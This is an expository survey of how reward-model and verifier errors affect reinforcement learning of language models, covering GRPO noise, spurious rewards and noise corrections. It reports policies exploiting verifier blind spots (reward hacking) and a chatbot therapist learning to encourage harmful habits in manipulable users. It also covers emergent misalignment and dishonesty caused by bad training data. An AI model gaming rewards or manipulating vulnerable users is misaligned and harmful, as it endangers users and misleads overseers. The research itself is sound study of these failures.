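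The gain grew with data in the same way, though slightly less neatly, when the researchers drew the labels at random according to the gold model's preferences. This made 33.6 per cent of the labels differ from the exact ones.

These peaks are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers located them with the gold score. A real developer can't see the true value of her policy's answers, so she may stop too early or too late. The experiments reweighted or selected answers from a fixed model rather than training a policy.

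Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, apply a similar theory to much more capable systems. They consider an agent pursuing a fixed objective defined over outcomes, and measure how many bits of information the objective contains about what its designers want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent will do much worse than one that behaves at random unless the objective contains an impractically large amount of this information.

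In their example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on passing tests. An agent that takes random actions will probably never get a change accepted. A superhumanly capable agent could eliminate outages in some extreme way that nobody would want. Limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids this catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much like stopping at the peak of the measured curves.

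Marklund and colleagues consider situations in which almost all possible outcomes are nearly worthless and optimising an arbitrary objective leads to one of them. Someone who rejects this assumption has no reason to accept their conclusion. Their theorem is consistent with the reassuring bound, because a reward that was right to within 0.01 for every possible outcome would contain an enormous amount of information about what people want, and they argue that designers could not supply that much.

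### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

Developers usually choose between reward models by their accuracy on test comparisons. Accuracy is an average, so it has the same weakness as average error. It also ignores how far apart the two scores in each comparison are.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* why the distances between scores matter. In reinforcement learning, an answer becomes more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, it hardly changes the policy, even if it ranks them all correctly. The researchers measure this spread by the reward variance and prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold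 lower variance raises this minimum time tenfold. The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

A 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained with several reward models, while another reward model supplied the true reward. One of the training reward models ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were compressed into a narrow range. The table shows how well each property predicted the rise in true reward after one pass through the data.

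| Property of the reward model | Correlation with the rise in true reward |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from an existing dataset | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.94 |

The squeezed reward, though perfectly accurate, produced much slower progress than less accurate ones. Early in training, some imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. The negative correlations shouldn't be taken too seriously, because they come from only a handful of reward models, and including the squeezed one makes accuracy look worse than it would in a typical selection.

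Accuracy mattered more with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could fall. One publicly available reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training against it raised its own score the most, but its low accuracy kept it from producing the largest gains in true reward. High variance therefore makes the policy change faster, but the change is more likely to raise the true reward if the reward model is accurate. For best-of-n selection, where only the ranking counts, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

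Some of the same researchers followed up by studying which errors do harm. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified policy and find that some errors speed up learning. Suppose the best answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8, and all others −1. The starting policy gives the mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Trained on these values, the policy first learns to give the mediocre answer almost every time. It then learns very slowly, because nearly all of its answers receive the same reward. If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy learns to give the best answer without first settling on the mediocre one.

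Other errors make little difference. An answer that scores below the policy's average generally becomes rarer even if its exact score is wrong. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect, but this is guaranteed only for a fixed amount of training. For longer training, those answers must be rarer at the start, and the required probability shrinks exponentially with the length of training. The guarantee is therefore consistent with the example of the faulty state, because a rare error that is harmless in a short run can still dominate a long one.

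To test this on real language models, Shang and colleagues trained four of them with each of 13 reward models. They compared ordinary accuracy with a version that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when the worse answer scores below the policy's average. The new measure usually predicted the rise in true reward better, but its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

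They also tested partial credit on requests whose answers had to meet two conditions. When one condition was much easier at the start, giving half the reward for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both taught it both. But in some other cases, partial credit worked and all-or-nothing rewards failed.

Other researchers have tried to build better tests of reward models. *R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons for their verdicts, and also finds that verdict accuracy only weakly predicts the quality of the resulting policy. A score based on both the verdicts and the reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with policy quality on one benchmark. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the difference between benchmark accuracy and policy quality the "proxy gap", and reports that its own benchmark predicts the results of best-of-n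 selection and reinforcement learning much better than other benchmarks. Both results come from the developers of the new measures. Since the best reward model depends on the policy and on how long training lasts, a single score is unlikely to predict the outcome in every case.

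## How much reward noise can reinforcement learning of language models tolerate?

Random verifier errors mostly slow training, as long as the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Errors that repeat do more lasting damage. A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake every time the question comes up, and if a verifier always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, the policy can learn to produce it.

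### Learning from a group of marked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions whose answers a verifier can check, such as maths and coding problems. One widely used method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Each round of GRPO has four steps.

1. The policy writes several answers to the same question, for example eight.
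2. The verifier gives each answer a reward of 1 (right) or 0 (wrong).
3. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's advantage.
4. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

If the verifier accepts three of the eight answers, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each accepted answer has an advantage of 1.29, and each rejected answer has an advantage of −0.77. If the verifier accepts all eight or none, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

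Now suppose the verifier makes random errors. It accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, and the policy is right with probability a. Then

expected reward = at + (1 − a)f = f + Ja, where J = t − f

J is the verifier's informativeness, f is its false-positive rate, and 1 − t is its false-negative rate. A verifier that accepts 70 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones has a J of 0.5, and the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.5a, where a is the policy's accuracy. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raises the expected reward by only 0.005, but right answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. The constant 0.2 makes no difference, because GRPO compares each answer only with others in its group.

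When J is zero, right and wrong answers receive the same average reward, so the rewards carry no information about correctness. When J is negative, wrong answers receive more reward on average, and training makes the policy worse. A verifier that reverses each verdict with probability e has a J of 1 − 2e, the same factor that applies to flipped labels and flipped preferences.

### What group normalisation changes

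Verifier errors also change how much rewards vary within a group, and GRPO divides by that variation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups the average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong ones by

J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q = f + Ja

Here q is the share of answers that the verifier accepts. The table compares an exact verifier with the 70/20 verifier from the example.

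| How often the policy is right | Gap with exact verifier | Gap with 70/20 verifier | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.1 | 9.3 |

Rad and colleagues estimate that halving J roughly doubles the training needed. By their formula, that holds when the policy gets a question right about half the time, but the increase is much larger for a policy that is nearly always right. When most answers in a group are right, an exact verifier rejects only the rare mistakes, and dividing by the small standard deviation makes the correction strong. Almost all the answers that the 70/20 verifier rejects in such a group are right.

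The slowdown therefore grows as accuracy improves. Late in training, cutting the remaining errors tenfold takes about three times as many steps in total with an exact verifier, but ten times as many if the verifier rejects some right answers. Training keeps the faster rate if the verifier's only mistakes are accepting some wrong answers, because every answer it rejects is wrong.

In this theory, a policy that trains for long enough reaches the same accuracy whenever J is positive, a result Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". This holds only if the policy gets the question right at least occasionally, since GRPO can only strengthen answers that the policy writes, and if training has no KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty, the policy settles where the effects of the penalty and the reward balance. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so noise then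 lowers the final accuracy as well as the speed of learning.

### Testing the threshold

To test the predicted threshold at J = 0, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with about 3 billion parameters, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran unit tests on each answer and flipped the pass/fail results at chosen rates. They used groups of eight answers and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The table gives the share of 594 new problems that the model solved on its first attempt, according to the unflipped results. Before training, it solved 12.8 per cent.

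| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was positive, hardly changed when J was zero and collapsed when J was negative. At a J of 0.7, the policy had improved by the end of the runs about 70 per cent as much as it did with clean rewards. At a J of 0.3, it had improved between 20 and 40 per cent as much. The runs were too short to show whether training with noisy rewards eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with clean rewards.

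The collapse at −0.1 was surprisingly complete for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that the length limit on answers may have contributed. A failing model may write longer answers, and the training software gives no reward to answers it cuts off, even if they were on the way to being right. This would push the effective J further below zero.

The two settings with a J of 0.3 suggest that false acceptances do more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues' formula for the gap explains this finding better than their result about late training, which they say it supports. The late-training result favours the verifier that never rejects a right answer, but that verifier did worse here. When the policy gets a question right 13 per cent of the time, the gap is 1.6 with only false rejections and 0.7 with only false acceptances. With groups of eight, the difference in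 how strongly training favours right answers shrinks to about a quarter, because the verifier that makes only false rejections accepts nothing in most groups. So false acceptances may be worse while a policy is weak, and false rejections once it is strong.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported large gains from random rewards, although a coin toss has a J of zero and so should teach a policy nothing. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The table gives the improvements they reported.

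| What earned a reward | Improvement on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Matching the model's own majority answer | 27.1 points |
| Matching an incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
| A coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Putting the final answer in the required format | 13.8 points |

According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier noise, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2 models or made them worse, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer competition. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and found the same contrast between Qwen and Llama, but only marginal gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a version already trained to follow instructions.

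Researchers have proposed at least three explanations.

The first concerns clipping, a safeguard in GRPO that stops training from changing a token's probability too much in one round. *Spurious Rewards* argues that clipping favours behaviour the model already tends to show. If the limit is a 20 per cent rise, a token with a probability of 1 per cent reaches it at 1.2 per cent, but a token at 90 per cent can never reach it, because its probability can't exceed 100 per cent. Random rewards raise and lower tokens' probabilities equally often, but clipping limits more of the increases for rare tokens, so behaviour that was already common becomes more common. In Qwen, one such behaviour was reasoning in the style of computer code, which seems to help it with mathematics.

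The second explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems, which is known as contamination. When researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model had not seen, only correct rewards produced stable gains.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes contamination because its training datasets do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen's training data. This is a weak reply to the MATH-500 finding, which concerns the test problems. The paper suggests instead that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the model's entropy, or how varied its answers are. *Checking the Checkers* describes a third explanation along these lines, in which the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal and the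 gains depend on how strong the model already is. Some models outside the Qwen family also improved.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also traces the gains to what a model can already do. The study replaced each question with random tokens and assigned rewards by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Even without a real question, the instruction can elicit useful behaviour, and some random updates make that behaviour more common.

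The measured gain from training also depends on how researchers prompt the untrained model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that the official chat format sharply lowered the accuracy of untrained Qwen models, and that a format mismatch probably made the score at the start of training too low. Part of the gain may therefore be the models regaining accuracy they had lost because of the prompt format.

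These explanations are compatible, and the studies differ in too many ways to separate them. In every study, random rewards bring out an ability that the model already had. The studies don't show that a policy can learn something new from a verifier that provides no information.

### Were the wrong labels really wrong?

The result for incorrect answers is harder to reconcile with the theory, because a verifier that rewards only incorrect answers should have a negative J. Shao and colleagues used answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, inspected 20 of these answers and found eight correct. Some problems had several valid answers but only one on record, and the checker sometimes failed to recognise the recorded answer when it was written in another form.

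Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. They used GPT-5 Pro to list the valid answers to each problem, a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge to find matches, and manual inspection to test the judge. They removed 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers, which left 12,769 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was less accurate when trained on the remaining wrong answers than when trained on correct ones, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another competition. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the right format.

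In the table above, the model trained on incorrect answers scored only 5 points lower than the one trained on correct answers. The gap with the re-verified set was almost twice as large, although differences in training settings may account for some of the increase. Zhu and Kang's result challenges the claim that wrong labels are nearly as good as right ones, but it does not test the coin-toss result. They also trained on random whole numbers as reference answers, which left accuracy 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model's. But a random reference answer is different from a random reward, because the policy rarely matches it. When one answer out of 16 does match, its advantage is 3.9, so training reinforces it very strongly.

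Even when every reference answer was wrong, accuracy did not collapse towards zero as it did in Rad and colleagues' experiment. This is probably because wrong answers to different problems follow no common rule. Training can teach the policy a particular mistake on a particular problem, but new problems require different mistakes. The policy carries over only what the rewarded answers share, such as their format.

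Training on the wrong answers still did some general harm. The same model had generated them, so it reproduced them easily, and its average reward was 149 per cent higher than on correct data. Its answers also became less varied. With one attempt per problem, it matched or slightly outperformed the untrained model, but with several attempts its success rate was up to 6.1 percentage points lower. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make and weakens its incentive to explore.

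They found the same kind of loss with naturally occurring mistakes. In BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, they checked 600 training examples and corrected 372 (62 per cent). They trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on both the original and the corrected examples, then tested them on a separately corrected benchmark. Models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower. The loss is modest for such a high error rate, perhaps because correct queries still earned rewards on the other 228 examples.

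### Fresh errors and repeated errors

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 answers per problem and a reward equal to the share of unit tests passed. In their main experiment, they used a set probability to decide whether to reverse every test result for all 16 answers to a problem, and repeated the random draw each time the problem came up. The table gives the average score on 90 other problems late in training. Before training, the average was 0.487.

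| Groups reversed | Score | Change from exact verifier, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At 50 per cent, J is zero, and the four runs varied greatly. The reward still carried some information, because the researchers never reversed the penalty for answers without a proper code block. Part of the improvement in the other rows may also come from learning to present code correctly.

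Reversing the rewards of a whole group together is probably the mildest way to add this much noise. If a tenth of groups are reversed, the rewards in the other nine-tenths are all still correct. If a tenth of rewards are reversed independently, only 19 per cent of groups of 16 have no errors. The difference is greatest once a policy is nearly always right. When every answer in a group passes every test, reversing the whole group leaves all the rewards equal, so the policy doesn't change, whereas reversing a single reward gives a correct answer an advantage of −3.9.

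Plesner and colleagues compared both kinds of error at a rate of 10 per cent. They also tried reversing either the result of one test for a whole group or individual test results independently. The table gives the best score from each run, averaged when there were several runs.

| What the researchers reversed | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| All results for a group | 0.891 | 0.900 |
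| One test for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one answer | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Errors shared by the whole group did less harm on both models, although most settings had only one or two runs. With Llama 3.1 8B, reversing 10 per cent of groups lowered the best score only from 0.658 to 0.651, in a single noisy run. Qwen3 8B scored about 0.60 on difficult science questions whether the researchers reversed none, 5 per cent or 30 per cent of the groups, with one run each. All four kinds of error have the same J, so J alone doesn't determine how fast a policy learns.

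The designs of the four studies differ as follows.

| Study | Main models and task | Error | Does the same error repeat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rad and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B, Python | Random flips of individual verdicts | No |
| Shao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | Random rewards or incorrect reference answers | Only for reference answers |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics; five larger models, database queries | Incorrect reference answers | Yes |
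| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, Python | Random reversals, mostly of whole groups | No |

Zhu and Kang disagree with Shao and colleagues about incorrect answers, but differ from Plesner and colleagues mostly in emphasis. With 10 per cent of reference answers wrong, Zhu and Kang measured an average loss of 1.5 points, which is well within Plesner and colleagues' interval for reversing 10 per cent of groups. Zhu and Kang conclude that no noise rate is safe, which is compatible with Plesner and colleagues' point that a policy can still improve under moderate noise.

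At a 50 per cent error rate, repeated errors did less damage than random reversals. Zhu and Kang's models lost roughly 3 to 7 points, whereas reversing half the groups removed almost all information about which programs worked. With half the reference answers wrong, J is still 1 on the other half of the questions, so the policy can learn from them. The average error rate doesn't show this difference. But random reversals below 50 per cent can average out over a longer run, while a wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake on every pass through the data.

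### Correcting for known error rates

Research on corrupted rewards predates the use of RLVR on language models. As Plesner and colleagues recount, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues formalised the problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) and identified conditions under which an agent can still learn the best behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2020) used a table of error rates to construct a reward that is correct on average, and applied it to control tasks.

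Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, developed two corrections of this kind for language models. The backward correction replaces the verifier's reward R with

(R − f)/J

For the 70/20 verifier, an accepted answer receives a corrected reward of (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6 and a rejected one receives −0.4. The average reward is then 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1 for a right answer and 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect verifier. This correction resembles the corrected loss for flipped preferences. As J approaches zero, the corrected rewards become very large and training may become unstable.

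The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, here 30 per cent. It gives accepted answers a weight of 0.3 and rejected answers a weight of −0.7. The average weight is zero for right answers and −0.5 for wrong ones, so the policy learns by moving away from wrong answers. On average, the update points in the same direction as it would with a perfect verifier.

Ordinary GRPO would cancel the backward correction, because subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation gives rewards of 1.6 and −0.4 the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and pass the corrected values directly to the update. This makes their comparisons harder to interpret, because the corrected and uncorrected runs differ in normalisation as well as noise correction.

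With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, both corrections came close to the results of exact rewards in most of the models tested. A more realistic test used a rule-based checker that rejects correct answers in unfamiliar forms. During training, a small language model reviewed a sample of the checker's rejections to estimate the false-negative rate, and the forward correction was then applied. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

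| Policy | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language model as judge | Checker with second opinions | With forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

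The correction gave the highest average for every policy, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the checker alone.

In another test, the verifier accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected 5 or 45 per cent of right ones, depending on their format, so J was at least 0.35. Yet uncorrected training lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while the corrected versions reached more than 31 per cent. The simple theory does not predict this fall, because right answers in either format received more reward on average than wrong ones. Either the theory omits something important about this kind of noise, or the uncorrected run had another problem that the change in normalisation happened to fix.

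Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on wrong reference answers and found no consistent benefit, even when they supplied the true noise rate. Models trained with the forward correction on the original BIRD examples scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than models trained with ordinary GRPO on corrected examples. We should expect this because the method assumes that the verifier has the same error rates on every question, with a positive J. When the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every right answer, so J can't be positive, and rescaled verdicts can't be used to identify the right answer.

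### When the verifier has a fixed blind spot

A verifier can also make the same mistake across many questions, for instance by accepting any answer that begins a certain way. Such answers can be so rare at first that J is almost 1, but training can make them common.

Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers, 2 per cent of ordinary wrong answers and all wrong answers of a special kind. At the start, the policy is right half the time and one in a thousand of its answers is of the special kind, so J is 0.93. The update that Rad and colleagues derive for training limited by KL multiplies each kind's share by a factor proportional to exp(s × acceptance rate), where s measures the amount of training.

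| Amount of training (s) | Right answers | Special wrong answers | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.49 |
| 5 | 98.8% | 0.3% | 0.94 |
| 50 | 97.6% | 2.4% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 77.1% | 22.9% | 0.96 |
| 150 | 21.7% | 78.3% | 0.99 |
| 200 | 2.2% | 97.8% | 1.00 |

Training looks successful for a long time. It first eliminates the ordinary wrong answers, which are easy to remove. The special wrong answers gain only slowly on the right ones, because the verifier accepts them only slightly more often than the right ones. By s = 10, almost all the remaining wrong answers are special, and J has fallen below zero even though the policy is right more than 99 per cent of the time. The average reward rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the reward will not notice the decline, much as when a learned reward model is overoptimised.

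So a positive J at the start does not guarantee a good result. Right answers must also receive more reward than every kind of wrong answer the policy can write, just as a classifier needs the right label to be more common than each wrong one. Stopping at s = 5 or using a sufficiently strong KL penalty would have avoided nearly all the harm. With a penalty weight of β, the ideal policy multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward/β), so β = 0.02 gives the policy at s = 50.

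Real verifiers have blind spots like this. Cai and colleagues cite tests in which language models used as judges accepted 35 to 66.8 per cent of wrong answers that began with a stock phrase about solving the problem step by step. In their own experiments, all four policies did worse with a judge as the only source of reward than with the rule-based checker. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 12.6 per cent accuracy with the checker but 8.7 per cent with the judge, which was below its accuracy before training.

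Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with language models that predicted whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training and fell to 0.652 by the end, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Both judges accepted over 90 per cent of correct programs, but the smaller one accepted more incorrect ones. The researchers ran each judge only once and did not identify which mistakes the policy exploited. Their experiments with artificial noise contained no fixed blind spots, so the small losses in those experiments don't apply to a judge of this kind.

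Whether a policy finds a verifier's blind spot depends partly on the policy. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy too weak to produce an answer that triggers the blind spot can't exploit it. It also cites an experiment in which Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its reward even after researchers primed it to, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A verifier that works well for one policy may therefore fail for a more capable one.

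## When can rare errors do serious harm?

A low error rate limits the damage only if no single error can do much harm. If the worst possible error does harm H, an error rate of p does at most p × H of harm per decision on average. At one error in 10,000 decisions, this average is negligible if H is a wasted minute but alarming if H is the loss of a power grid. A few extreme errors can outweigh all the others, as they do when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

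An average also does not show who is harmed. If all the errors fall on one recognisable group, the system can fail that group every time and still look accurate on average.

### Feedback from a manipulable minority

Companies can train chatbots on ratings from ordinary users, such as a thumbs up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a few users reward harmful advice. A language model played the users, who told a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling or drinking. Most rated sound advice highly, but a "gameable" minority gave high ratings when the therapist encouraged the habit.

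The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, it learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while still giving the others appropriate advice. The researchers saw little sign that the effect would fade if gameable users were even rarer.

Only a small part of the feedback was wrong overall, but most of the feedback from gameable users was wrong, just as most of the blurred X-rays in the earlier example had the wrong label. The training method may also have increased the share of wrong feedback in the training data, because it used only the highest-rated and lowest-rated sixteenths of the conversations. If conversations from all users were ranked together, 2 per cent of users could supply up to 32 per cent of the positive examples.

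A minority this small should matter much less if the policy can't recognise it. Suppose that harmful advice raises a gameable user's rating by g and lowers anyone else's by l. If a share s of users is gameable and the policy treats everyone alike, harmful advice pays only when

s × g > (1 − s) × l

If 2 per cent of users are gameable, giving harmful advice to everyone raises average reward only when g is more than 49 times l. Once the policy can tell the two groups apart, giving harmful advice only to gameable users raises average reward whenever g is positive, however few of them there are.

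In some follow-up experiments, where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues made gameable users harder to tell from the others. In one, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, so the policy could identify gameable users only from the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent with the others. In another, the only difference was the users' favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the others. The policy learned to use this cue, and it learned the harmful behaviour faster than when the profiles described gameable users as gullible.

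Paid raters are safer in this respect, because a model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can exploit weaknesses that raters share but can't target individuals. Williams and colleagues note that raters who chat with the model themselves are an exception, since they may reveal something about their habits.

The policy trained with 2 per cent gameable users had the same average scores as the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so the scores gave little sign of the problem. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training mix, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

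These users were simulated, and their profiles often made the gameable ones easy to identify, so the experiments don't establish how often real feedback would produce such behaviour. They do show that even a small share of bad feedback can produce it when the policy can identify which users that feedback comes from.

### How many bad examples does it take?

Bad training examples can also affect behaviour on unrelated tasks. Models trained on insecure code or incorrect medical advice sometimes give harmful answers to questions about other subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on narrow sets of examples about medicine, finance and sport gave misaligned answers to 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent, respectively, of prompts from outside those fields. The study did not vary the share of bad examples, so it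 can't show how quickly the effect shrinks as they become rarer.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tested much smaller shares of flawed examples, drawn from mathematics, coding and medicine and mixed into an otherwise clean training set. A share of 1 to 5 per cent was enough to cause what the report calls substantial dishonesty, and smaller shares caused less. The effect appears to be graded, with no safe threshold in the range tested.

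*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) found a smaller effect from biased users. When they made up 10 per cent of the users whose interactions went into training, the model's deception rate rose from 26.94 to 30.51 per cent, a relative increase of about 13 per cent. The lower rate is from before this training, so part of the rise may be due to the training itself rather than the biased users.

Increases of a few percentage points in misaligned answers are hard to interpret, because training on harmless data can produce similar numbers. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, describes models trained on unusual but harmless preferences. By a common definition, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9 per cent) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5 per cent) were misaligned after training on a taste for toilet humour. An earlier study of training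 on malicious code reported 4.0 per cent.

The best control is a harmless version of the same dataset. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), earlier work found that such versions do not cause comparable misalignment. This need not contradict the results for aesthetic preferences and toilet humour, which came from different datasets with no harmful counterparts. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that reported rates also depend on the model, the training set-up, the judge and the scoring threshold, and that a model that training has made less capable can be mistaken for a misaligned one. These problems probably cannot explain rates of around 30 per cent, but they might explain effects of 3 or 4 points.

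The share of bad examples in a dataset is a crude measure of the harm they do. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* estimated how much individual examples contributed to misalignment and found that sorting them into good and bad misses important differences. Two datasets with 5 per cent bad examples could therefore have quite different effects.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also found that a fixed amount of bad data did more harm when it was spread over many topics than when it was concentrated in a few, though the study tested only one model at one scale. The result makes sense if training reinforces what the bad examples have in common. A model can fit bad medical advice by learning to give bad advice about medicine, but when the bad advice covers ten topics, a general change of character is the simpler way to fit it. The study found that the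 model already contained a representation of such a character before it was trained on the bad examples.

### From accuracy to safety

A system that makes many decisions needs far better accuracy than a system that makes one. If each decision goes wrong independently with probability p, the chance of at least one error in n decisions is

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Error rate | 100 decisions | 10,000 decisions | 1,000,000 decisions |
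|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

The figure of 63 per cent recurs because, when p is small, the chance of at least one error depends almost entirely on n × p, the expected number of errors. If a system makes a hundred times as many decisions, its developers must reduce the error rate a hundredfold to keep that chance the same.

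A commenter on Davis's dialogue used this kind of reasoning against the argument from digits, saying that a powerful system that people use a vast number of times would need to be far more reliable than the digit classifiers, which were roughly 90 per cent accurate. At that accuracy, the chance of at least one mistake in ten images is about 65 per cent.

Such reliability is also hard to demonstrate. If a system passes N independent tests without an error, its developers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. To show that the rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million tests without an error, and the result would apply only to situations like the ones they tested.

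Another commenter replied that the formula may not fit a system that reflects on its own goals and beliefs. Someone who suddenly concluded that they ought to kill everyone would wonder why this decision was so unlike their others and look for a mistake before acting. The commenter expected advanced AI systems to do the same, and said that a system that couldn't reflect and whose errors were independent would be more frightening.

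Even an imperfect check of this kind would help a great deal. If errors occurred on average once in 10,000 decisions and reflection caught 99 per cent of them, the chance of at least one uncaught error in 10,000 decisions would fall from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent.

But the system would check its decisions against its own goals, so it would have no reason to reject a decision that followed correctly from a mistaken goal. The same commenter therefore concluded that the relevant question is how many errors, and how large, developers can tolerate while a system forms its stable goals.

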